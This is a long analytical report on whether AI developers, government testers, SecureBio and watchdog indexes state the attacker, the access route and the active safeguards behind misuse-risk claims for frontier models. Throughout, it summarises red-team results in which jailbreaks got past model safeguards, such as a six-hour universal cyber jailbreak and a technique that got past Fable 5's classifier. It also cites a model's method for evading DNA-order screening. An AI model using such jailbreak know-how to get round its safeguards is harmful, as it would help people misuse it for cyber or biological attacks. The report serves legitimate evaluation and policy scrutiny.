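These opening paragraphs also omit the attacker and the first finding in the card's summary, that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesise a known weapon. The summary describes a lesser ability than the full CB-1 definition, about a dozen pages later, which also covers deploying the weapon. Anthropic also expresses more confidence in the summary, where it "judges", with some uncertainty, that the model has this ability. Alongside the full definition, it says that it is difficult to be fully confident whether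 a model passes.

The November post is the clearest of the three on access. Anthropic wrote that Fable's safeguards allow it to offer the model to all users, and that organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedicine can apply for Mythos. This explanation of the release is true even when read alone, but it is hard to test because "strong" safeguards could mean ones that stop only a curious student or also a patient group with a good jailbreak.

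### OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) makes two claims about cyber misuse, one of which is that the model does not cross the Critical threshold. As evidence, OpenAI cites tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, in which the model found bugs and some building blocks of an exploit but did not produce a complete working attack by itself "under the conditions tested".

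OpenAI doesn't state in the post how long the model had, what tools it used or whether its refusals and filters were on. The refusals and filters matter most because OpenAI trained the model to refuse prohibited cyber work, so the model might have failed only because it refused to continue.

OpenAI doesn't mention safeguards in its footnotes on two hacking benchmarks, ExploitGym and ExploitBench, though it gives other details of the tests. For ExploitGym, it explains that it used a faster, early version of its API and then rescaled the timings to match the public version. As a result, some runs appear to exceed the two- and six-hour limits even though they stayed within them. For ExploitBench, it gives the testing software and the number of repeats.

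OpenAI also says it expects the safeguards to meaningfully constrain prohibited offensive use, and it gives much more detail about this claim. Classifiers check the output as the model writes it, and in higher-risk cases the system can pause while a larger model reviews the conversation. Flagged activity can also lead to a review of the whole account. To test these layers, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours (about 80 years of computing on a single A100 chip) searching for universal jailbreaks. It does not report how many it found or how often they worked. Its closest description of an attacker is the phrase "determined or adaptive misuse", which covers both amateurs and professional criminal groups.

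The access route is explicit for the preview. At the US government's request, OpenAI first gave the models to a small group of trusted partners through its API and its coding tool, Codex, and planned to add ChatGPT users within weeks. Adding ChatGPT users doesn't affect the threshold claim, but it matters a great deal for the claim about constraining misuse. OpenAI acknowledges that no evaluation can represent every product configuration.

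The statement that the model "does not cross the Cyber Critical threshold" is true if OpenAI's tests were sound, but on its own it could easily be misread as saying the model isn't dangerous. OpenAI guards against this in the next few lines by warning that benchmarks can't capture every use and giving that uncertainty as a reason for the phased release.

### Conditions that news reports dropped or restored

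Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Previews GPT-5.6 Sol And New Model Family* repeats the threshold claim and goes straight on to the safeguards, leaving out the browser tests and the phrase "under the conditions tested". This omits little information, since OpenAI had not explained the conditions, but readers could at least see from the phrase that there were some.

News coverage of releases seems to repeat the access condition more often than the others, probably because a restricted launch is newsworthy. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.6 Sol Cybersecurity Model, Restricts Early Access* includes the restriction in its headline. In September 2026, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* reported both Astra's "critical" cyber rating and OpenAI's plan to initially limit the model's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers.

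Coverage of Claude Fable 5 in June varied in how strongly it described the model's safeguards. The Straits Times' *Anthropic releases ‘safe’ version of its Mythos AI technology* (2026) used "safe" in the headline, but a caption below described guardrails that make attacks on computer networks "difficult". Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported safeguards that "prevent everyday coders" from hacking infrastructure with the model or asking about sensitive biology. "Prevent" is stronger than "difficult", though "everyday coders" gives some idea of the attacker.

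At least one jailbreak technique soon got past the safeguards. On 1 July, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that Fable 5 had returned with a new classifier that blocked this technique, which had prompted US export controls, "in over 99% of cases". The Axios sentence may still have been correct if the technique was beyond an everyday coder, but the word "safe" has no such qualification. The 99% figure also needs a condition, because it refers to one known technique and an attacker may find another.

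News reports can also supply conditions missing from a release announcement. *New Claude Model Triggers Safeguards at Anthropic*, a press report on Opus 4, describes trials of how much a model without the usual constraints could help a novice trying to make a bioweapon, compared with Google search and earlier models. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic told the reporter that Opus 4 performed at a "significantly greater" level than either. The article gives the threat actor, safeguards and baseline for this result, which doesn't appear in the main text of Anthropic's post.

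### The case for a short post with a link

A developer can reasonably reply that a post doesn't need to repeat all the test conditions in the system card. OpenAI, for example, refers readers of its preview to the system card for both its safety evaluations and its safeguards. Readers who need the conditions can look them up there, and including them all would make the post too hard for most customers to read. Keeping the details in one place also makes conflicting descriptions less likely.

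This argument justifies leaving out grading rubrics and model snapshots, but not a word that decides whether a sentence is true, such as "direct" in the Mythos 5.1 post. The three conditions also take up little room. Anthropic could have stated them in 28 words: "Without safeguards, this model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, so the public gets it only behind filters." It would be uncomfortable to say this in a product launch, which may explain its absence better than length does.

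A link also does nothing for people who see only a headline, and some claims have no card to link to.

### The cryptography statement of 5 December 2026

In a joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the findings "aren't an immediate threat to the public". No system card or technical report accompanies the claim, so any conditions have to be in the statement itself.

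The companies describe no attacker. They mention "adversaries" only to argue that slowing legitimate research won't stop others from making similar discoveries. The access route is *partly stated*. The models are unreleased, and the companies have restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and withheld their methods. The safeguards are also *partly stated*. Both companies are "increasing" protections on their commercial and internal models so that the models don't help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, but they don't describe the protections or give a date for completing them.

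All these measures cover people who might get the findings, or help in repeating them, from Anthropic or OpenAI. Another laboratory could find the same weaknesses independently, since the flaws are in the mathematics and, as both companies acknowledge, American labs are not the only ones doing research. Whether the threat is "immediate" therefore depends partly on how soon someone else could make the discovery, which the companies don't estimate. The best clue is that they have moved up their switch to quantum-resistant encryption, which doesn't share the weaknesses, from several years away to the first half of 2027.

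The words "to the public" also narrow the claim considerably. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) sets the claim beside two US government statements from 2 December. In one, the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". In the other, the NSA and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements.

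All three statements could be true if, for example, only a foreign intelligence service could exploit the weaknesses soon. Government secrets might then be at serious risk while ordinary people's bank accounts were not. This is a guess, and readers can't tell from the statements whether it is right because they don't specify the attacker.

Chowdhary (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic*, reported the claim under a headline stating that the flaws "pose no immediate threat", leaving out "to the public". The omission turns a claim about ordinary people into one about everyone, which is much harder to reconcile with the NSA's warning.

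*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week in which conflicting warnings unsettled markets. The joint statement left some questions open because the companies did not name the affected algorithms. The Rupture Brief points out that Bitcoin owners still could not tell whether the elliptic-curve mathematics behind Bitcoin's signatures was affected. The price rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 and then fell back the same day.

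A short reassurance can be enough without describing the attacker when nobody relies on the weakened algorithm. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) named its two targets, the signature scheme HAWK and a simplified version of the widely used cipher AES, and reported that the attacks "do not currently affect any production systems", so it hardly mattered who might carry them out. The December weaknesses are in cryptography that people do rely on, so the attacker matters a great deal. Naming the algorithm might have helped attackers find the flaw, but saying whether an attack would take a criminal's laptop or a state's data centre would probably have revealed much less.

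## Do government and independent testers state the conditions more fully?

Government and independent testers don't consistently state the conditions more fully. The clearest reports come from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risk. Both have stated exactly which safeguards were on during a test, as the best system cards do. But testers rarely explain how an attacker would reach the model, and their cyber results often describe the target in more detail than the attacker. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives useful detail about skill levels, but its broadest public report doesn't name the models tested.

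### Capability scores, safeguard tests and studies of people

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of tests of more than 30 models. It reports three kinds of result that are easy to confuse. A capability score measures how well a model does a task, ideally with its safeguards off. A safeguard test measures how hard it is to make a protected model comply with harmful requests. A study of people measures uplift, which is how much a model helps them do a task.

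| Kind of result | AISI's example | What a reader usually learns | What a reader still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability score | The best models complete 50% of apprentice-level cyber tasks | The difficulty of the task | Who would use the model, and whether they could get the tested version |
| Safeguard test | An expert needed 10 minutes to get past one model's protections and over 7 hours for a newer model's | The skill and time of the person attacking | Whether the answers would help anyone do harm |
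| Study of people | Non-experts had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol | Who the users were, and what they had for comparison | Which safeguards were on, and whether the public gets the same version |

In a Frontier Model Forum (2025) report on third-party assessments, developers similarly separate tests of a model's capabilities from tests of the measures meant to contain them. A good result on one is weak evidence about the other. Using data from a public attack competition, AISI found that models' general ability explained less than a tenth of the variation in how well they resisted attacks.

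AISI's cyber levels come closer to describing an attacker than most capability scores do. Its glossary says an apprentice has one to three years of professional experience, and gives opportunistic criminals and less-skilled hackers for hire as examples, though its list of milestones equates the level with less than a year's experience. But the levels describe a person who could do the task without AI. The 50% score means that a model can do half of these tasks, but doesn't measure how much skill somebody needs to direct it.

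The safeguard test covers requests related to biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. AISI had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested. It expects that a novice would need far longer than its expert did, though it gives no estimate. It also warns that getting a model to comply may not indicate risk, because compliance doesn't show whether the answer is accurate or usable by a novice. The increase from ten minutes to seven hours is therefore good evidence that one developer's protections were stronger than another's, or than its own earlier ones, but it doesn't show how much harm they prevent.

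CSIS cites the third result. AISI gives a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9 for the 4.7 figure, but not the success rate in the internet-only group, and a ratio of odds is hard to interpret without it. Hypothetically, if 10% of that group had succeeded, the same odds ratio would put the group with AI at about 34%, and if 40% had succeeded, at about 76%. AISI doesn't name the models or say whether they could refuse, so a reader can't tell whether a member of the public would get the same help.

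AISI also reports that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. This correlation is weaker evidence of uplift, because more diligent people may both use the model more and do better anyway.

The safeguards condition is unclear throughout the report. AISI says in an appendix that it tested models through an API, in some cases before release or "with different safeguards" from the public version. It doesn't name the models, so readers can't tell which results this affects. AISI also often lacked access to fine-tuning, so its scores may understate what someone with downloaded weights could achieve. Pooling the results is reasonable for AISI's purpose of showing a trend, but readers can't use the pooled results to judge a particular product.

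### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

AISI and the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, began by testing American models together. AISI lists joint pre-deployment evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. In their survey, Staufer and colleagues found that reports from this period, including some by government institutes, gave little information about testers' access.

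CAISI has since published a series of evaluations of Chinese models. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four US models on 19 benchmarks. Its main misuse figure comes from a safeguard test. According to *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a summary from NIST, which houses CAISI, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US reference models.

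NIST's summary doesn't describe the attacker or say whether the testers ran DeepSeek's models themselves or used the company's service. The 94% figure is most relevant to an attacker who can only send prompts, not to one who has the weights. The four US models included gpt-oss, which also has public weights, but NIST doesn't say which of the four the 8% covers.

CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in November 2025 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. Digital Watch reports in *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* that the DeepSeek model was about eight months behind the leading US models on CAISI's overall measure. That figure compares capabilities and doesn't measure how far Chinese safeguards lag.

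By July 2026, CAISI was stating its safeguards condition clearly. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), on an open-weight model from another Chinese developer, has a paragraph headed "Safeguards Configuration". CAISI ran the US models without system-level safeguards (filters outside the model) to measure capabilities, and with those filters on, as they are for the public, to test safeguards. It left every model's trained refusals in place in both.

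The access condition is also clear for GLM-5.2. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers without added filters, to match the access a person hosting the model would have. It warns that such a person can also remove the model's refusals, so its safeguard results give only a lower bound on how easily the model could be misused.

On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The US models could still refuse during this test, while GLM-5.2 never refused in a separate safeguard run on ten of the tasks. The US lead in underlying ability may therefore be larger than the gap in scores.

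In CAISI's safeguard tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 overtly malicious cyber requests but none of the ten exploit-development tasks. Headlines saying that the model "refuses malicious cyber requests" and that it "helps develop exploits" would therefore both be accurate. CAISI explains the difference by noting that the second set lacked an openly malicious purpose. It doesn't specify the skill, money or time of the person making the requests.

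Two weeks later, AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of a newer Moonshot model, Kimi K3. The main test in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable US models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

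The two institutes conclude from that one success that Kimi K3 can autonomously attack small, weakly defended business systems when someone directs it to and gives it initial access to the network. They describe the target well, adding that the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. They describe the attacker only as the person who supplies the instruction and the initial access. This excludes anyone who can't get into the network, but the attacker could still be an amateur with a stolen password or an intelligence service.

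The comparison with US models also depends on access. The US models were tested with their system-level safeguards off, which is not how the public gets them. Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3's weights within days, and the model's safeguards hadn't stopped it from attempting the attacks. Judging which model an ordinary criminal could use requires comparing Kimi K3 with the filtered US products, and the joint assessment has no capability scores for those.

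In a separate analysis that month, AISI accounted for this difference in access. It found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well on AISI's shorter cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. AISI therefore includes the access route in its claim but still doesn't specify the attacker.

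### AISI's cyber tests of American models

AISI's tests of the leading closed models are mostly capability scores. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports an internal estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could complete, measured by the time they take a human expert, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI had previously estimated a doubling time of eight months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. A longer task doesn't imply a more skilled attacker. If anything, a model that can work for longer by itself needs less from its user.

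The published scores for GPT-5.5 show how much a result can depend on conditions other than the attacker. According to OpenAI's summary of AISI's work in the GPT-5.5 system card, the model solved 66.7% of the hardest short tasks on a single try, the second-highest score of any model AISI had tested. Digital Today's second-hand account of AISI's own 30 April report gives an average of 71.4%, ahead of Mythos at 68.6%. Two months later, in the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI gave GPT-5.5's score on AISI's expert-level tasks as 85%. Its record on the 32-step network attack had also risen from one success in ten attempts to two.

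OpenAI doesn't explain the changes. AISI may have used a later version of the model, allowed more computing or changed the set of tasks. OpenAI reports in the GPT-5.5 card that AISI saw performance still improving at the highest computing limits it tried. A useful rule from a working group described by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026) is that a result describes a specified system, including its safeguards, under a specified procedure, including the evaluator's access. In its account of a July 2026 meeting in Seoul, AISI reports that an international network of institutes had completed its first guidance for third-party evaluators, which should make results easier to compare.

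Scores also depend on the number of tries. GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of the hardest tasks at least once in five tries, against 66.7% on a single try. The five-try score is more relevant to a patient attacker who can check whether an attack worked, and the single-try score to one who has only one chance before the defenders notice.

OpenAI gave AISI two versions of GPT-5.5, one representative of the launch model and one with reduced refusals, but it doesn't say which produced the scores, so the safeguards condition is *partly stated*. The condition is even less clear in the GPT-5.6 card, where OpenAI says only that AISI had "early access to GPT-5.6 Sol". The newer model completed the network attack in seven of ten attempts. OpenAI does repeat AISI's caveats that the claim applies only to small, poorly defended networks that the model has already entered.

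OpenAI is more precise about CAISI's part in testing GPT-5.5. For the hands-on cyber work, CAISI's experts used the launch versions and switched to the version with reduced refusals when the model refused. For biology, CAISI considered how the model might help biology experts in hypothetical national-security scenarios, and found no sign of a broad increase in relevant abilities over the GPT-5 helpful-only model. The biology result is one of the few government results with a stated attacker, but its baseline is an earlier AI model, so it doesn't show that GPT-5.5 adds nothing to an expert's ordinary tools.

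AISI also tested GPT-5.5's safeguards. Its experts needed six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify the final set because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem. In the next passage of the card, OpenAI reports that the launch configuration blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from separate red-teaming campaigns. OpenAI doesn't claim that this result confirms a fix for the problem AISI found.

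Readers can also take a government institute's name in a system card as an endorsement. AISI wrote in October 2024 that the science was too young for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe.

### SecureBio's reports and OpenAI's summaries

SecureBio publishes its own accounts of tests that OpenAI also summarises, so readers can compare the two. In its report on GPT-5.5, SecureBio states that it had access to two pre-release versions from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the API's biological content filters off. The model's trained refusals were still on. The later version scored 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test, higher than any other model SecureBio had tested, and outperformed all the human experts who took it.

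SecureBio also had three of its PhD scientists spend about 22 hours in open-ended conversations with the two versions. They found that the models tended to discuss risky topics conceptually and withhold practical detail. SecureBio concludes that this probably limits how much the models help novices, but that they may still help experienced people, for example by pointing them to promising research directions. The report therefore distinguishes novice from experienced attackers, but its evidence about novices is indirect because everyone who used the models in these conversations was an expert.

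OpenAI's summary is fair on most points. It includes the dates, the disabled filters and the strong benchmark results. It also includes SecureBio's warning that nobody had systematically tested the safeguards against jailbreaks, and the conclusion that the models' potential to help experts plan remains a critical concern. But it omits the distinction between novices and experienced actors, and the finding that some refusals still contained useful parts of an answer. Without that finding, a reader would assume that a refusal gave the user nothing.

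The two accounts differ on one finding. OpenAI writes that the tested versions had "stronger guardrails" against providing actionable and dual-use knowledge than its previous leading model. SecureBio describes the same behaviour as "consistent with" earlier OpenAI models such as GPT-5.4. On SecureBio's refusal benchmark, GPT-5.5 refused fewer harmful prompts than GPT-5.4, but SecureBio draws no conclusion from this because GPT-5.4 had its filters on and GPT-5.5 didn't. Nothing in SecureBio's public report supports "stronger", though OpenAI may have worked from an earlier draft or from the scientists' impressions.

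SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers both a launch candidate and a "railfree" version, SecureBio's term for helpful-only. On a task about evading the checks that companies run on DNA orders, the railfree version set a new record while the launch candidate refused outright, so readers need to know which version produced a result. The report adds that the method the model found would be inconvenient in practice. OpenAI reports the record, the version and the inconvenience, but leaves out the launch candidate's refusal, even though it reflects well on the product.

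The gap is smaller on a test of whether models can rebuild published biological AI tools. OpenAI reports 85% for the railfree GPT-5.6, up from 82% for GPT-5.5. SecureBio's summary gives 82% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If that is the score of the safeguarded launch candidate, that model scored no higher than GPT-5.5, and removing refusals could account for part of the railfree model's three-point gain.

A developer's summary can be more specific than the tester's own about who might benefit. OpenAI's summary names laboratory experts with limited computing experience, while SecureBio's post refers more generally to "expert uplift", though SecureBio also has a longer technical report.

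SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol's biology safeguards separately after the model's limited release. The model refused 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%. OpenAI's summary of the assessment, which covers testing before release, doesn't include the 66% figure.

The meaning of the 66% depends on which kind of account SecureBio used, and its post doesn't say. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a benchmark that includes 144 harmless prompts and 149 dual-use prompts that a model should refuse for the general public but answer for verified researchers. The GPT-5.5 report gives a total of 542 prompts, which leaves 249 that a model should refuse for everyone. If "high-risk" covers both the 249 and the 149 dual-use prompts, a model that treated SecureBio as a verified researcher and behaved perfectly would refuse 249 of 398, or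 about 63%. If it covers only the 249, a score of 66% is a serious failure.

### Marks for seven results

The marks below apply to the testers' own public accounts, not to OpenAI's summaries.

| Result | Threat actor | Access route | Active safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI: models complete half of apprentice-level cyber tasks | Partly stated: levels of task difficulty | Not stated | Partly stated: sometimes "different safeguards" |
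| AISI: over 7 hours to get past biological safeguards | Stated: an expert, with novices slower | Partly stated: apparently hosted models | Partly stated: layers given only as examples |
| AISI: 4.7 times the odds of a feasible protocol | Stated: "non-experts" | Not stated | Not stated |
| CAISI: GLM-5.2's cyber ability | Not stated | Stated: self-hosted weights | Stated: trained refusals only |
| AISI and CAISI: Kimi K3 can attack weakly defended systems | Partly stated: someone with "initial network access" | Partly stated: open release planned | Partly stated: on, but not described |
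| SecureBio: GPT-5.5 could help experts plan | Stated: "expert actors" | Not stated | Stated: filters off, refusals on |
| SecureBio: GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk prompts | Not stated | Partly stated: after a "limited-access release" | Partly stated: "biology safeguards" |

The testers stated the access route for only one of the seven results, and the safeguards for two. The six Anthropic claims marked earlier did better on both. The comparison is a little unfair to the testers, because three of the seven results come from AISI's pooled report, and because Anthropic controls access to its models while a tester may not know the release plan. But CAISI stated the route for GLM-5.2, and SecureBio could have said whether its warning about experts applied to ordinary accounts.

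### What testers withhold, and who decides

AISI leaves out some information on purpose. It withholds details of its methods for high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, which is a good reason. It also leaves out the models' names, because it wanted to show trends rather than compare developers. That omission is a greater loss to readers, since naming a model and its safeguards wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. AISI also knows far more than it publishes. *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that AISI had until then shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, so officials may have known conditions that the public did not.

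SecureBio's published rules follow AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that SecureBio helped to write. Under these rules, SecureBio discloses which model configurations it had for each evaluation, the period of access and any funding. It also says when its access was too limited to assess something relevant.

The developer sees a SecureBio report before publication and can identify confidential business information for redaction, but it can't remove a result for being unfavourable. SecureBio withholds hazardous biological information based on its own list of prompts that models should refuse, on advice from academics, civil society and governments, or on both. It also states whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions, so readers know when something important is missing.

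The developer writes the summary in a system card, so none of this applies to it. Where disclosure is appropriate, SecureBio publishes its own report or statement to keep its findings from being taken out of context, and the "stronger guardrails" sentence is a good argument for doing so.

The AEF-1 requirements that SecureBio lists cover evaluator access and the tested safeguards well, but they don't include a description of the attacker. STREAM requires one, but neither set of requirements covers the attacker's access route.

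## Do watchdog ratings check whether the conditions are stated?

Watchdog ratings touch on the conditions but don't check them systematically. The two most detailed are the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies, and the nonprofit SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scores company safety policies. Together they have 102 indicators and criteria, and none checks whether a misuse-risk claim states the attacker, the access route and the active safeguards. Stanford University's research centre CRFM also publishes the Foundation Model Transparency Index (2025), which assesses how much companies disclose about their models.

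| Rating | Subject | Evidence | Nearest item to the three conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Safety practices of 9 companies, on 37 indicators | Public documents and a company survey | How testers drew out dangerous abilities |
| SaferAI's ratings | Safety policies of 12 companies, on 65 criteria | The policies alone | Whether testers' methods match an attacker's efforts |
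| Foundation Model Transparency Index, December 2025 | Disclosure by 13 companies | Reports by the companies or the index team | Protections added after training, and their effect |

### How the AI Safety Index arrives at a grade

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. For the July 2026 index, its staff collected public documents up to 3 June and sent a 35-question survey to the nine companies, five of which answered. The staff summarised this evidence in grading sheets for seven outside experts on AI research and governance, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

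The 37 indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Each reviewer gives a company one letter grade per domain instead of scoring individual indicators. Reviewers weigh the indicators as they see fit and may skip domains outside their expertise. The institute averages the reviewers' grades into a domain score, then averages the six domain scores into an overall grade. It keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential.

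Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 points (C+), and Mistral lowest, with 0.33 (F). OpenAI's score of 2.28 was graded C in the results table but C+ in the accompanying text, probably because a C+ is worth 2.3.

Misuse testing is graded mainly under Risk Assessment, where grades ran from C+ for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to F for Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral. This domain is a sixth of the overall score, so a company that raised its grade there by a full letter through better testing reports would gain only 0.17 points overall.

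The grades are also a few model generations old. They cover Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 but not the Fable and Mythos pairs or GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out after the evidence cut-off.

### What the indicators ask about testing

The six Risk Assessment indicators cover dangerous-capability tests, elicitation, human uplift trials, independent review of a company's own tests, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who report safety flaws.

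The elicitation indicator comes closest to checking the safeguards condition. It assesses how clearly a company explains the methods it used to bring out a model's full abilities, such as extra computing power, tools, fine-tuning and better prompts. A company could describe all of these without mentioning refusals. The grading sheet records model versions with reduced or removed refusals for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI. The entry for Google DeepMind lists longer thinking, tools and multi-turn prompting, but no such version. The sheet has no elicitation details for the other four companies.

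The institute prints this indicator beside a requirement from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code requires elicitation to match the capabilities of potential misuse actors and the context in which the developer expects people to use the model. To show compliance, a developer would have to say who the attacker is and probably how that person gets access to the model. But the institute includes the legal texts only as background and tells reviewers that they are not a grading rubric. Making this requirement part of the indicator would be an easy improvement, since the text is already on the page.

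The indicator on uplift trials is more explicit about safeguards. Companies are expected to test models without built-in safety filters to find the worst case. They are also expected to compare people with and without AI, use realistic tasks and publish their methods. The only participants specified are "domain-relevant experts", and there is no criterion for whether they resembled the assumed attacker, who in many biological thresholds is a novice.

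No company had run an uplift trial on the flagship model the institute assessed. Anthropic had run two on the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. In one, PhD-level experts had to work out how to reconstruct a difficult virus. For Google DeepMind, the sheet mentions an earlier laboratory trial by Panoplia Laboratories, which compared novices using several models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, with novices using only the internet. One reviewer called the lack of trials "a big threat vector". Without trials, cards also lack the participant descriptions that help identify the attacker.

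The sheet gives far more detail about the testers' access than about the attacker's. According to the companies' survey answers, outside testers had at most two to three weeks of continuous access to models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind before release. OpenAI's testers could use a helpful-only or base model without filters, while Google DeepMind's had an API with the safety filters disabled. The survey is useful here because some of this information doesn't appear in the companies' own cards.

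The institute covers attackers' access in a different domain, Current Harms, under an indicator on whether fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. It records that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral release the weights of their leading models without protections against tampering, and that the other six companies keep theirs private. This information is in a separate sheet from the weapons tests, and reviewers don't have to connect the two.

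### The nine-developer table on chemical and biological tests

For each company's flagship model, the institute summarises the chemical and biological tests, the safety decision and the reasons for it. It describes evaluations for five of the nine companies and finds no details for DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral. It reports that Z.ai released the same version it had tested, but not what the tests were.

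The marks below show what a reviewer could learn about the three conditions from these summaries and the elicitation entries. They don't cover the system cards, which may contain more detail.

| Company and model | Risk Assessment grade | Threat actor | Access route | Active safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | C+ | Not stated | Not stated | Partly stated: some helpful-only versions |
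| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | C+ | Not stated | Not stated | Partly stated: reduced refusals for outside testers |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | C+ | Stated: "low to medium resourced threat actors" | Not stated | Not stated |
| Meta, Muse Spark | D+ | Partly stated: "threat actors" | Not stated | Stated: risk given with and without mitigations |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | D- | Not stated | Not stated | Stated: safeguards removed |
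| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral | F | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The three companies with a C+ have different gaps. A reviewer reading about Google DeepMind learns who the attacker is but not whether the tested model could refuse. The reverse is true for Anthropic, at least in part. Because both have the same grade, someone who sees only the grade can't tell which condition is missing, or that any is.

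Meta and xAI state the safeguards condition most clearly, although they have lower grades. This doesn't make the grades wrong, because reviewers also considered the range of tests and the use of outside testers. One reviewer found "gaping holes" in xAI's assessment, which had no data on whether the model could speed up AI research. But a C+ is poor evidence that a company describes its test conditions better than a company with a D-.

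Summaries, like grades, can hide a gap. In its Risk Assessment findings, the institute credits the leading companies as a group with testing helpful-only versions of their models, but its elicitation entry for Google DeepMind doesn't mention any.

The institute's summaries omit some conditions that the developer stated. For example, the summary for Opus 4.7 shortens Anthropic's CB-1 threshold to the ability to produce "non-novel" weapons, leaving out the threat actor. The sheets link to the cards, so a careful reviewer could find the missing condition, but nothing in the summary would prompt them to look.

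The Opus 4.7 entry also states that the company released the version used in the final round of tests, and that testers used several snapshots, some of them helpful-only. A reader can't tell which scores came from which version. Anthropic's later card for Mythos 5.1 has the same problem, so a summary can inherit it from the company's own card.

The summaries in the cyber section list hacking challenges, simulated networks and the tools available to the model, but none describes an attacker. The developers' own cyber claims often leave out the attacker too.

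### Changes since July 2025

In the July 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute found chemical or biological tests for four of seven companies. It labelled the detail in each company's reporting as high, moderate or minimal, and counted the pages on safety. Anthropic's card for the Claude 4 models had 36 pages on the most severe risks, compared with one in Meta's card for Llama 4 and none in DeepSeek's technical report on R1.

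These labels were a poor guide to the quality of reporting on individual tests. Claude Opus 4 got "high", while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both got "moderate". But in Reed and colleagues' comparison, o3's best evaluation met a larger share of the STREAM criteria than Opus 4's, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's met the smallest share of the three.

By November 2025, the Future of Life Institute had replaced the labels with descriptions of each company's tests and methods. It found evaluations for five of eight companies, now including xAI, though Meta still gave no details of its methods. It had also begun to note whether each company had released the version it had tested.

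In the November edition, only Anthropic's entry gave the attacker's skill level. It distinguished tests of help for "low-expertise actors" from tests of whether a model could accelerate advanced or state-scale research. The July 2026 edition dropped this distinction but added a description of the attacker to Google DeepMind's entry, so there was still only one company whose entry described the attacker.

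Reporting on safeguards improved more. In November, only Anthropic's chemical and biological entry mentioned helpful-only versions. By July 2026, Meta's did too, and it distinguished the unmitigated model's risk, which Meta rated high, from the risk remaining with mitigations, which Meta rated moderate or lower. Part of this change comes from the companies' own reporting, since Meta published a much fuller report for Muse Spark than for Llama 4. None of the three editions links a company's chemical and biological results to an attacker's access route.

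### Weak protection against whom?

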